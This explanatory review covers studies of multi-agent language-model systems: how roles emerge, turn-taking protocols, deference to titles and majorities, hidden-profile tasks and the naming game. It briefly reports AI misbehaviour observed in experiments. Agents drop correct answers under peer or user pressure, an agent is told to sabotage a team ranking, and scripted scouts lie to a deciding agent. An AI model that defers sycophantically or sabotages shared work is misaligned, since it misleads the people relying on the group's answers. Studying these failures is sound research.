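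The single-model groups fit the habit explanation better. Eight copies of LLaMA 3.3 70B had the same app to plan and the same opportunity to specialise, but their profiles stayed much alike. If group discussion pushed members into complementary roles, the copies should have developed different profiles too. However, El Kandoussi tested only this model in groups of copies. The comparison is also flawed because error notices interrupted only the mixed groups. The hosting service had withdrawn their eighth participant, DeepSeek R1, so every attempt to call it posted an error notice in the chat.

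In the main mixed condition, the seven working models also differed consistently on all five traits across 21 runs. Fixed habits would produce this result, but so would roles the models took in response to one another, because each model always worked with the same six others. An experimenter could test this by removing the model that usually leads and checking whether another starts leading in its place. If the remaining models' profiles don't change, they probably reflect habits.

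The agent's failure was a small version of this test. El Kandoussi found 13 genuine reactions to it in the main condition, spread over six of the 21 runs. Agents merely noted the absence in eight of these, took over the missing member's work in two, and redistributed it in three. Agents can evidently adjust to a missing member, but five such adjustments in 21 runs are too few to explain seven distinct profiles.

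The prompt experiments show that the profiles depend partly on the prompt as well as on habit. When El Kandoussi replaced neutral labels such as "Agent-A" with the models' real names, similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.77. All the agents wrote more about technology, led less and agreed less. The models were unchanged, so the names must have altered their behaviour. Real names reveal a model's brand and sometimes its size, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. With an empty prompt, similarity rose to 0.89. Removing only the list of colleagues made no difference, and removing only the agent's own name raised similarity to 0.68, which could be due to chance.

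The most likely explanation is that models have different habits, which conversation brings out and some prompts suppress. The models do behave differently, but this does not amount to an emergent role, because no condition showed agents settling into a role that the others had left unfilled.

Mixing models doesn't guarantee a useful difference either, because models from different companies often make the same obvious first choice. In the target task from *Theory of Scene*, pairs of Qwen3.5 agents with an ordinary reasoning prompt cleared all the targets 41% of the time. Replacing one agent with a Gemma 4 agent raised this only to 53%.

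### Taking turns

Speaking order can separate even identical agents, because the second agent reads something that the first did not. The largest study of its effect comes from Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, who gave groups of 4 to 256 agents business problems such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. Dochkina compared four main protocols, which differ in what an agent knows when it chooses its role:

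- **Coordinator.** One agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role and a phase of the work. The others then carry out their parts in parallel.
- **Sequential.** The agents work in a fixed order. Each reads everything its predecessors have finished, chooses a role for itself and contributes, or decides to stay out.
- **Broadcast.** All agents announce the role they intend to take at the same moment. Each then reads the announcements and makes a final decision, again at the same moment as the rest.
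- **Shared.** The agents can consult a record of who did what on earlier tasks, but they all choose and work at once without seeing each other's current choices.

A judge model scored each solution from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. Dochkina divided the total by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25. A pilot with eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, using the two hardest of four levels of task, gave these averages:

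| Protocol | Model calls for *N* agents | Score | Points out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | *N* | 0.724 | 11.6 |
| Coordinator | *N* + 1 | 0.640 | 10.2 |
| Broadcast | 2*N* | 0.510 | 8.2 |
| Shared | *N* | 0.503 | 8.0 |

Dochkina then compared the two best protocols using 16 agents and stronger models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767 on tasks with several phases. Sequential's lead was about the same with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

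Seeing finished work helps agents avoid duplicating it. Suppose the first agent writes the risk analysis for the security plan. The second agent reads it, has no reason to write another, and may turn to the budget. Under Shared, both agents see the same task and history, so both may write the risk analysis. Announcing intentions only partly solves the problem. If two agents announce a risk analysis, each can see the clash, but both may then switch to the budget. Dochkina adds that intentions can change and old records may not suit the present task, whereas a finished section is a fact that later agents can build on.

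Yang and colleagues' agents could also read earlier work, but they repeated it. Their prompt asked each agent for an answer, while Dochkina's let agents pick a different job or do nothing. The tasks also differed, since a mathematics problem has one answer and a migration plan has many sections. Seeing earlier work seems to keep agents from repeating it only when they have something else to do and are allowed to do it.

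Dochkina attributes Sequential's success mainly to agents being able to read finished work, but also advises designers not to assign roles in advance. The comparison with Coordinator only weakly supports that advice, because agents under Sequential both choose their own roles and read each other's finished work, while agents under Coordinator do neither. Later agents in a sequence may also correct earlier mistakes, which would raise the score even if no agent specialised. A fairer comparison would have a coordinator assign the roles and then let the agents work in order, each reading the work of those before it.

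The roles agents chose were short-lived. Sixteen agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 115 different role names in ten tasks and seldom kept one from task to task. Across a larger set of runs, Dochkina counted 5,006 role names from groups of eight agents and 5,010 from groups of 64, which suggests that the count depends on something other than group size. Different names may also describe the same work. The agents chose a job to suit each task, and a role that lasts for only one task is not stable enough to count as emergent.

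Abstention is better evidence that agents respond to one another, because an agent has to judge that its contribution would add little. In one Sequential experiment, 38 of the 60 inactive agents had chosen to withdraw. Under Coordinator, the coordinator had left out all 60 inactive agents. Claude agents abstained in 8.6% of cases and GLM-5 agents in 0.8%. In the largest groups, with 256 agents on simple tasks, about 45% of the agents stayed idle, and quality was no better than with 64 agents.

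Dochkina also reports that hierarchies formed spontaneously and grew deeper with harder tasks. Hierarchy depth is the length of the longest chain of agents in which each depends on the one before. It averaged 1.22 on the simplest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest, and reached 2.0 in groups of 64. Dochkina interprets this as at most two layers of management. But an agent that writes a budget from another's cost estimates depends on that agent without taking orders from it, so the measure can't identify a leader.

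Removing agents tests more directly whether a group relies on one member. In groups of 32, Dochkina removed either a random agent or a central one (a hub), and quality recovered within one iteration in both cases. Every agent was linked to every other, however, so the hub had no more links than any other agent. The result suggests that such a group can easily replace a member, but it is weak evidence about groups in which everyone follows one agent.

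Self-organisation did not help every model. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their own roles and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles. Dochkina concludes that models need a certain level of ability before autonomy helps, and suggests that GLM-5's agents were worse at judging their own competence. Two models are not enough to locate that threshold. GLM-5 also scored higher under Sequential (0.800) than under Coordinator (0.713), so its agents could organise themselves well enough when they took turns and read each other's finished work. Their weakness may lie in choosing a role without that information.

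All these scores come from language model judges, with no human graders. Dochkina used a different model for judging than for the agents, but acknowledges that such judges may prefer longer answers, which could favour a protocol in which every agent adds to what came before. The tasks were also synthetic. The paper's headline describes a 25,000-task experiment, but its table of experiments adds up to 20,810 tasks. Elsewhere Dochkina calls 20,810 the number of unique configurations and 25,000 the number of runs.

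### Names, personas and titles

Designers can also separate agents by describing them differently, but this works only if the agents can infer from the descriptions who should do what. In *Theory of Scene*, two agents on the same model received the labels "Leader" and "Follower" but no advice on how to use them. With randomness switched off, they never cleared all the targets. They couldn't tell from the labels who should take which target, so both went for the same one, collided, and changed plans in the same way.

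The agents that achieved near-perfect results with a label also had further instructions. Each was told to work out from the scene whether the team should split up or converge, plan how to divide the whole team's work, and then take the part that matched its own label. Being identical helps the agents here, because they will usually derive the same plan and need the label only to settle who takes which half. With these instructions, even the plain labels "A0" and "A1" gave a success rate of 92.7%, while "Leader" and "Follower" gave 100%.

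More detailed personas can make differences between agents last, as Christoph Riedl found with a group guessing game. They may have less effect on a long project, where agents read far more than their opening instructions. Anthropic tested this by having swarms of agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and code repository. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. The second specified the kinds of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third named one agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

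The three prompts made little difference. The games were bad in every case, with baffling interfaces and a pace too fast for human players, so the CEO title alone evidently did not make the swarm competent. Because no arrangement produced a decent game, designers can't learn which arrangement is best by comparing the games. The quality of the games also doesn't show whether the agents followed the CEO's assignments.

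The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic measured how many proposed code changes the swarms merged into the main version, and how much of each file came from agents other than its main author. With 80 agents, the swarms on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but left most unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work.

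When agents keep to their own files, they divide the labour in a way that reduces conflicts without anyone having to decide who is best at what. The agents could be interchangeable and have claimed different files simply by starting on them, though an observer might see 80 specialists in such a repository.

### Separate experience

Identical agents also start to behave differently when they have different experiences and keep a record of them. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they could share findings and review one another's work on a forum. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

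The likely cause is the record each agent builds up. An agent that happens to find a memory error early has that success in its context, along with any tool it wrote to look for more, so searching for another is easier than starting on something new. The 18 agents with the same branch name, by contrast, chose it near the start, before they had any separate experience.

Using the model Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about ten flaws per million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. But roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable for the number of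 tokens they used. Only 12 of the flaws turned up in both searches.

The swarm's advantage therefore came largely from its freedom to search elsewhere. Specialisation may have helped too, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. A better control would be a swarm with the same freedom whose agents' memories were regularly cleared.

Agents duplicate work when they read too little of each other's, but reading too much can draw them all to the same idea. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes how agents with a shared memory all abandon their own lines of work to improve a stronger solution that one of them has found. SwarmResearch counters this by starting some agents with only the current code, so that they explore new approaches, while others inherit the full conversation behind a promising attempt and refine it. Another agent, called the Shepherd, decides what information each new agent receives.

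Larger groups may give agents more room to specialise. *Agensh* (2026) reports on self-organising groups that worked on large programming tasks. In groups of eight, agents agreed on how their components should connect and built them separately. Specialised roles appeared with 128 agents, and with 1,024 several agents shared each specialism. Agents that run for weeks can also become recognisably individual. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) simulated societies in which all the agents began with the same skills, yet an index of how fixed their division of labour had become reached 0.972.

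### When self-chosen structure works better

Letting agents choose their own work has a drawback, which is clearest when someone already knows how to divide the job. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents coding projects with 20 subtasks each. They assigned the subtasks in advance in one experiment, and in the other they let agents running on the same models claim subtasks themselves and discuss them as they worked.

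Teams with assigned subtasks finished faster than a single agent, with a median speed-up of 1.36. Teams that organised themselves were slower than a single agent, with a median speed-up of 0.88. They also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with four. Their agents edited the same file at once, overwrote finished work and started subtasks whose prerequisites did not exist yet. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything.

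The one advantage of self-organisation was that when an agent was slow, others could pick up the remaining work, which cut the typical wait for the slowest member from 2.64 seconds to 1.42. Whether that outweighs the conflicts depends on how unpredictable the work is. This experiment favoured assignment because the researchers had defined every subtask and dependency beforehand. In a real project, someone may have to discover them first, and any plan made before then could be wrong.

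Agents can also negotiate a division, but they have to make it specific and stick to it. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of coding agents to add two features to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and could send each other messages. Pairs using the now old models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features. Pairs rarely divided the work without being prompted. When they did, it was mainly in successful runs, where both agents had explicitly confirmed the split.

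Pairs of agents that sent a plan in the first turn produced conflicting code in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. But being able to message each other did not significantly raise the agents' success rate. Dividing up the files is easier than making sure the parts fit together. For example, one pair agreed exactly which lines each agent would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, so the combined program failed.

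The case for letting agents choose their own structure is strongest for open-ended work, where nobody can list the parts in advance and agents can see what others have finished. Dochkina's planning tasks and Anthropic's search for software flaws were both of this kind. In each, an agent could do useful work without waiting for permission, and one agent's poor choice did not undo another's work. Assigned structure is safer when the parts and their dependencies are known, particularly if agents will edit the same files at the same time. Dividing the work may bring no benefit for problems that one agent can solve alone, such as those in Yang and colleagues' study. For those problems, designers should look instead at who can approve or withhold an answer.

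Many systems could combine the two. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) presents LATTE, a method in which agents jointly maintain a graph showing the tasks and which ones depend on others. Any agent can claim a task, and the team can revise the graph as it learns more about the job. Agents still choose their own work, but they can all check the graph for the kind of dependencies that caused problems for Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams. Observers can also use the graph to see how the team divided its work.

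## When one agent defers to another

When agents that have worked on the same question disagree about the answer, one may defer because of its partner's title, its partner's reasons or the number of agents on the other side. Barkett studied the effect of titles by adapting the classic test of expectation states theory, in which Berger and colleagues paired enlisted personnel with supposed officers.

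### Senior and junior raters

Each trial used two fresh language model agents with no memory of earlier trials. Their instructions gave each one its own status from the start. The trial then had four steps:

1. Both agents read the same film review and separately rated its sentiment from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive).
2. The program introduced the agents to each other. In the main condition, one was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee".
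3. Each agent saw both ratings.
4. Each could keep or revise its own rating. The prompt told them that it was legitimate to consider a partner's judgement, and that accuracy mattered more than consistency.

The deference rate is the share of trials in which an agent moved its rating towards its partner's first rating by more than 0.01. If an agent first gave a rating of 0.8 and its partner gave 0.4, a revision to either 0.7 or 0.4 counts as deference.

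Barkett ran about 500 trials in each of six conditions. The identical pairs used two copies of GPT-4.1-nano. The unequal pairs combined GPT-4.1-nano with a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Pair | Labels | First agent deferred | Second agent deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Identical | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Stronger and weaker | Stronger senior, weaker junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
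| Stronger and weaker | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Stronger and weaker | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Stronger and weaker | Stronger junior, weaker senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

When a stronger model was paired with a weaker one, the senior label cut the stronger model's rate of deferring from 76% to 37%. The weaker model deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its label. Barkett concludes that status works mainly by making the senior firmer. Pairs of identical models support this less clearly, because the senior's rate fell by 18 percentage points compared with equal labels, but the junior's also rose by 15.

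The weaker model's deference rate may also have been close to its maximum. An agent can't move towards a partner that gave the same rating, but the rate seems to count such ties as trials without deference. If the two models agreed on a fifth of the reviews, for example, the highest possible rate would be 80%.

Ties also complicate Barkett's claim that ability matters more than status. With equal labels, GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to a stronger partner 78% of the time, while GPT-4.1-nano deferred to its own copy 44% of the time. But copies of one model probably give the same rating more often, which would lower their deferral rates. The stronger model also deferred about as often as the weaker one when their labels were equal, so the difference in ability did not create a hierarchy by itself.

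When the labels contradicted ability, they had almost no effect. Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of which of them is more capable. However, the introductions did not name the partner's model, and it is hard to judge ability from a single number. Perhaps GPT-3.5-turbo ignored its labels. Barkett could check this by giving senior and junior labels to two copies of that model.

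The wording of the labels mattered a lot. In a pilot, Barkett described only credentials and expertise, and the gap between the two agents was six points, which could easily be chance. The later prompts stated whose judgement should take precedence, so the agents may have been following an instruction about how to weigh two opinions.

The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to a hierarchy they are given. It can't show whether they would form one unprompted, or what would happen in a larger group or after repeated meetings. Both models are also small and now old.

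### Titles in longer conversations and newer models

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, found similar firmness in 12-turn conversations. Two agents discussed which of two texts was better, a question that seldom has a definite answer. The first agent was a member of the "General Public", and the second had a title such as judge, mentor or expert. The researchers also asked each agent privately for its verdict at several points.

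One experiment separated the effect of the title from that of the arguments by taking conversations between two "General Public" agents and changing only the second speaker's title. On one dataset, the second GPT-4o agent's first verdict matched its partner's opening verdict in 91% of cases without a title, but in 65% when it was an "Expert". For DeepSeek R1, the figures were 94% and 85%. The title made the second agent less likely to agree with its partner on this dataset, but on the other dataset DeepSeek R1's agreement was 87% with or without it.

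Choi and colleagues conclude that agents with titles prevail largely because they hold their position while their partners are willing to change theirs. A title gave an agent no influence when the agent rated both texts equally. Titles that suggested expertise or personal respect tended to have more influence than formal ones such as "Judge". By contrast, credentials had little effect in Barkett's pilot, perhaps because its agents exchanged only numbers, while Choi and colleagues' agents could argue for their views.

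These rates may not hold for newer models, whose results vary widely. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) cites an experiment by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Larger models may also give less weight to a label when they know something about the individual. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes tests in which 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1-nano upwards, shared out points. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group. Sharing points is a different task from revising an answer, but the result gives reason to doubt that Barkett's findings apply to larger models. None of these studies repeats Barkett's procedure on newer models.

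### Following a majority

An agent may defer to several others that agree with one another, even when they are wrong. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answer again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models abandoned a correct answer in 15.6% of these cases, compared with 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Unanimously correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

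The comparison exaggerates the difference. Half the peers in the baseline were already right, so unanimity added three votes for the right answer but at least five for a wrong one. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder. Models varied widely around the average. When its peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right. Gemma-2-9B mostly ignored its peers, giving up 18.4% of its correct answers and correcting 5.0% of its wrong ones.

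The number of peers giving an answer had more effect than their titles. Giving one peer in the baseline a title such as "team leader" only raised the loss of correct answers from 15.6% to 20.6%. As the number of peers with titles rose from one to five, models moved much more often to the answer those peers gave, whether it was right or wrong. But peers without titles always gave the opposing answer, so each added title also added a vote for the titled peers' answer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of titles from the effect of numbers.

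Agents also respond to who makes up the majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models against seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. Models adopted that answer in 13.3% of cases when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even meaningless labels had an effect, with the rate falling to 4.2% when the model was in "Group Blue" and its peers were in "Group Green". The models resisted the wrong answer more often because of their peers' group, which had no bearing on whether the answer was wrong.

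Having one ally who gave the right answer helped these models less than it helps people. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people followed a wrong majority about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. When the majority came from a model's own group, the model followed it about as often with a correct ally from that group (16.4%) as with no ally, and more often with an ally from the other group (21.4%).

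Asking models to reason step by step has mixed effects. It halved conformity to the unlabelled majority in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, models abandoned 36.5% of their correct answers when their peers unanimously disagreed, down from 63.9%, but they also became less willing to accept corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off between resisting peers that are wrong and listening to peers that are right.

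### Why an informed agent fails to lead

A majority can be especially misleading when its members all rely on the same incomplete information. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks. Suppose four agents are choosing between two houses. All four know the first is cheap and close to a school, but only one knows that its foundations are failing. The shared facts favour the first house, but the private fact should lead the group to choose the second.

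Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on decisions of this kind about hiring, investment and property, with 400 episodes for each model. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. In groups running on Mythos 5, the best model in the test, a majority voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. Choosing at random would have been right half the time, although some of the failures may have been tied votes.

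An agent with a decisive fact may not realise that the others lack it, or that it matters, and so may never mention it. If it does mention the fact, the others have probably been repeating the facts they share, and may already have agreed on a choice. Anthropic points out that human groups behave similarly. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that people discuss shared information much more than information only one member has.

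In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tried to find out which obstacle matters most. They tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks that they wrote or collected. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Newer models have since overtaken most of those tested.

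In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like a poor choice. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. Each fact means little until someone combines it with another agent's, so no agent can tell from its own information that its fact is important.

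Li and colleagues then forced every agent to state all the information it had in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. These agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was getting the facts into the conversation. It may also have helped that the facts were shared before any consensus had formed. Telling agents to share everything, without forcing them to, worked less well, with 46.7% accuracy on three tasks.

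A simple procedure achieved much of the same gain. For two rounds, each agent contributed one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 80% on the same 18 tasks without being told that their members had different information.

A group may not follow its best-informed member even when it knows who that is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave one member of each four-agent team expert information about which items would be most useful after a disaster at sea. When the team knew who the expert was, its ranking of the items had 59% more error than the expert's own. The gap was about the same (56%) when the team did not know.

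The other agents tended to compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. In a similar task about survival on the Moon, an expert explained why it would not move a heating unit up the list, but another agent still proposed a position in between. Holding firm, even with good reasons, is therefore not always enough to lead. Teams that compromised more did worse in two of the three tasks, though this is only a correlation. Compromising also seems to have protected teams from sabotage, since one agent told to ruin the ranking did little damage.

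Those teams used the older models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that drew on stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five academic benchmarks. Once each team knew which member was likely to do best on each question, it beat its best single model on four of the five. On the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 36% and its best model 29%. A team that adopted the correct answer whenever any member had it would have scored 47.5%. The title's claim that teams hold experts back is thus partly a comparison with this ideal. On these benchmarks, teams would usually have done worse by following the same model every time.

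### Deferring to evidence, a title or a head count

Deference is justified when the other agent's answer is good evidence about the question. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "authority deference bias" as letting an agent with authority sway a decision more than its evidence warrants. The agents choosing a house should therefore follow the one that knows about the foundations, even if it is the most junior. In Barkett's identical pairs, both raters were the same model and had read the same review, so the senior label was no evidence of accuracy. It justified neither the junior's extra deference nor the senior's extra firmness.

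A majority is good evidence only if its members could have made different mistakes. Suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, as copies of one model sometimes do, the vote is right only 60% of the time, and five matching answers are no better evidence than one. Agents that changed their answers after reading the others' also add little evidence, unless they checked the reasoning.

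How well an agent can check an answer also affects how often it defers. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports on models under pressure from a user to accept a particular answer. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned its answer in only one of 80 cases where it could solve the problem alone, but accepted the user's answer in 13 of 24 cases where it could not. Two models using maximum reasoning never adopted the user's answer in nearly 1,200 conversations. Deferring on a question one can't solve may be sensible, but only if the other party is more likely to be right, and a confident tone is weak evidence of that.

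Differences between models may affect a group more than professional titles do. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, connected 48 agents that repeatedly judged medical statements after reading a summary of their neighbours' views. Giving agents random professional titles changed how they individually revised their views but barely affected how far the group came to agree. Replacing some of the general models with models trained in fields such as medicine or chemistry had a large effect, and some agents became persistently more influential. Their influence does not prove expertise, because a group can agree on a wrong answer.

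An experimenter can test whether a group is responding to a fact or to the title of the agent who has it by giving the decisive fact to a different agent and keeping the titles the same. If the group still reaches the right answer, it is probably responding to the fact. If it succeeds only when the senior agent has the fact, the title is affecting whose information the group considers.

Agents can also learn from experience whom to trust. In another experiment by Anthropic, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Making agents more sceptical of everyone would help here, but it would also make them less likely to believe a lone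 informed agent. Qu and colleagues recommend giving an agent extra weight only for its measured reliability on the task, so the harness has to record which agents were right.

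## How a stronger model's view becomes the group's view

Agents that work together often have to settle questions with no right answer, such as what to call a variable or how to write a date. If one agent's choice prevails, its influence must come from something other than evidence or expertise. Researchers study this influence with the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995 to explain how a shared vocabulary can arise without anyone imposing it.

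### Agreement without a right answer

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, uses a simple setup in which a program repeatedly picks two agents at random, one to speak and one to listen. The speaker chooses a label for an object, and the listener records it in a memory that appears in its later prompts. The agents end up using the same label even though they earn no reward for agreeing.

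Tanaka attributes this to speakers having to pick one word. Suppose every agent is equally inclined to say "dog" and "cat". A speaker that happens to say "cat" makes the listener more likely to say "cat" to someone else, and these chance choices add up until all the agents agree. If agents could pass on their exact inclinations instead, each listener would learn that the odds are even, and nothing would change.

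The winning label varied from run to run in groups of eight GPT-4o agents, but "cat" won consistently in groups of 800. A single message barely affects the average of a large group, so random variations mostly cancel out and a weak preference for "cat" can decide the outcome.

These groups produced a winning label, but no leader emerged because all the agents were copies of one model. To find out which agents have influence, an experimenter needs agents that differ and a way to tell whose label won.

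### Mixing large and small models

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) built groups of 24 agents from three models in the same family. The Claude groups, for example, had eight agents each on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The labels were meaningless strings such as "fmhja", and each agent could remember 20 at a time. Before the game began, the researchers filled every Opus agent's memory with one label, every Sonnet agent's with a second and every Haiku agent's with a third. Each label an agent heard then replaced the oldest one in its memory.

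The prompt listed the possible labels in a new random order each time, and the researchers varied which model started with which label. This prevented a model from winning repeatedly just because its label came first or was more appealing than the others.

Each of seven model families played the game 108 times: Claude 5, Google's Gemini and Gemma 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and two generations of Qwen (2.5 and 3.5). In every family, the group settled most often on the strongest model's label, next most often on the middle model's and least often on the weakest model's. The group chose the largest Gemma model's label in 78% of that family's runs. In the three families with public sizes and downloadable weights (Gemma 4 and the two Qwen families), the group chose the smallest model's label in only 7% to 9% of runs.

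At first, all the agents' memories became more mixed, including those of the strongest model's agents. The group then moved together towards one label.

The larger model also won most contests between two models, with 12 agents each and a memory of only six labels. Each pair played 48 times:

| Larger model | Smaller model | Runs the larger model won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
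| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

A longer memory usually increased the stronger model's advantage. Against Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 32B won 56% of runs when agents remembered six labels and 92% when they remembered 40. GPT-5 gained nothing from a longer memory, winning 62% of runs when agents remembered 20 labels.

Minegishi and colleagues then mixed three models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of these runs, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%, all fairly close to the one-third expected by chance. They conclude that a model needs a large advantage in size or capability to dominate. But Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B won almost equally often despite scoring 85.2% and 69.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. General ability may therefore matter less in this game than the paper implies with the word "stronger".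 The main experiment can't separate the effects of size and ability, because the two rise together within a family.

### Why the larger model's label spreads

The proposed explanation starts with how an agent uses its memory. Suppose 12 of an agent's 20 remembered labels are "fmhja" and eight are "hdsad". It could say "fmhja" 60% of the time, matching its memory, or it could favour the majority label more heavily. Minegishi and colleagues call the degree of exaggeration the model's assertion strength, *w*, and describe it with this formula:

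*p*<sub>k</sub> = *m*<sub>k</sub> [1 + *w*(*m*<sub>k</sub> − Σ<sub>l</sub> *m*<sub>l</sub>²)]

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the agent outputs label *k*, and *m*<sub>k</sub> is that label's share of the agent's memory. The last term is the sum of the squared shares of all the labels, which is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 in the example. An agent with *w* = 0 outputs "fmhja" 60% of the time. The rate is 72% for the smallest Gemma model (*w* = 2.52) and 77% for the largest (*w* = 3.44).

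The researchers estimated *w* by comparing what each agent said during the runs with what was in its memory:

| Family | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

An agent with a high *w* is hard to persuade because the labels it hears have little effect on what it says while its own label still fills most of its memory. When other labels fill 40% of an agent's memory, the formula predicts that the largest Qwen 3.5 model says its original label 74% of the time and the smallest says its own 61% of the time. The large model's agents therefore keep adding their label to other agents' memories, while the small model's agents repeat more of what they have heard, including the large model's label.

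This is different from stubbornness. Once another label has the majority in its memory, a large model exaggerates that one instead.

Minegishi and colleagues suspect that *w* reflects in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the examples in its prompt. Larger models are generally better at it. The experiments did not measure in-context learning separately, so its link to *w* is a conjecture.

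### From one agent to the whole group

To describe the whole group, Minegishi and colleagues borrowed the idea of an energy from physics. The group behaves like a ball rolling over a landscape, and unanimous agreement on each label is the bottom of a valley. The energy is

*E* = −½ Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub> *x*<sub>k</sub>²

where *x*<sub>k</sub> is label *k*'s share of what the group says, averaged over all agents, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the assertion strength of the model that started with that label. When everyone says label *k*, its share is 1 and the energy is −*w*<sub>k</sub>/2. The valley is therefore deepest for the model with the highest *w*. For the three Gemma models, the depths are 1.72, 1.59 and 1.26.

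The group moves downhill according to the replicator equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how successful types spread through a population:

d*x*<sub>k</sub>/d*τ* = *x*<sub>k</sub> (*w*<sub>k</sub>*x*<sub>k</sub> − Σ<sub>l</sub> *w*<sub>l</sub>*x*<sub>l</sub>²)

The left side is the rate at which label *k*'s share changes. Time, *τ*, is measured in memory lifetimes. One lifetime is about 20 rounds of 24 interactions, long enough for an agent to replace everything in its memory. A label's share grows when its weighted share, *w*<sub>k</sub>*x*<sub>k</sub>, is above the group's average, which is the sum at the end of the equation.

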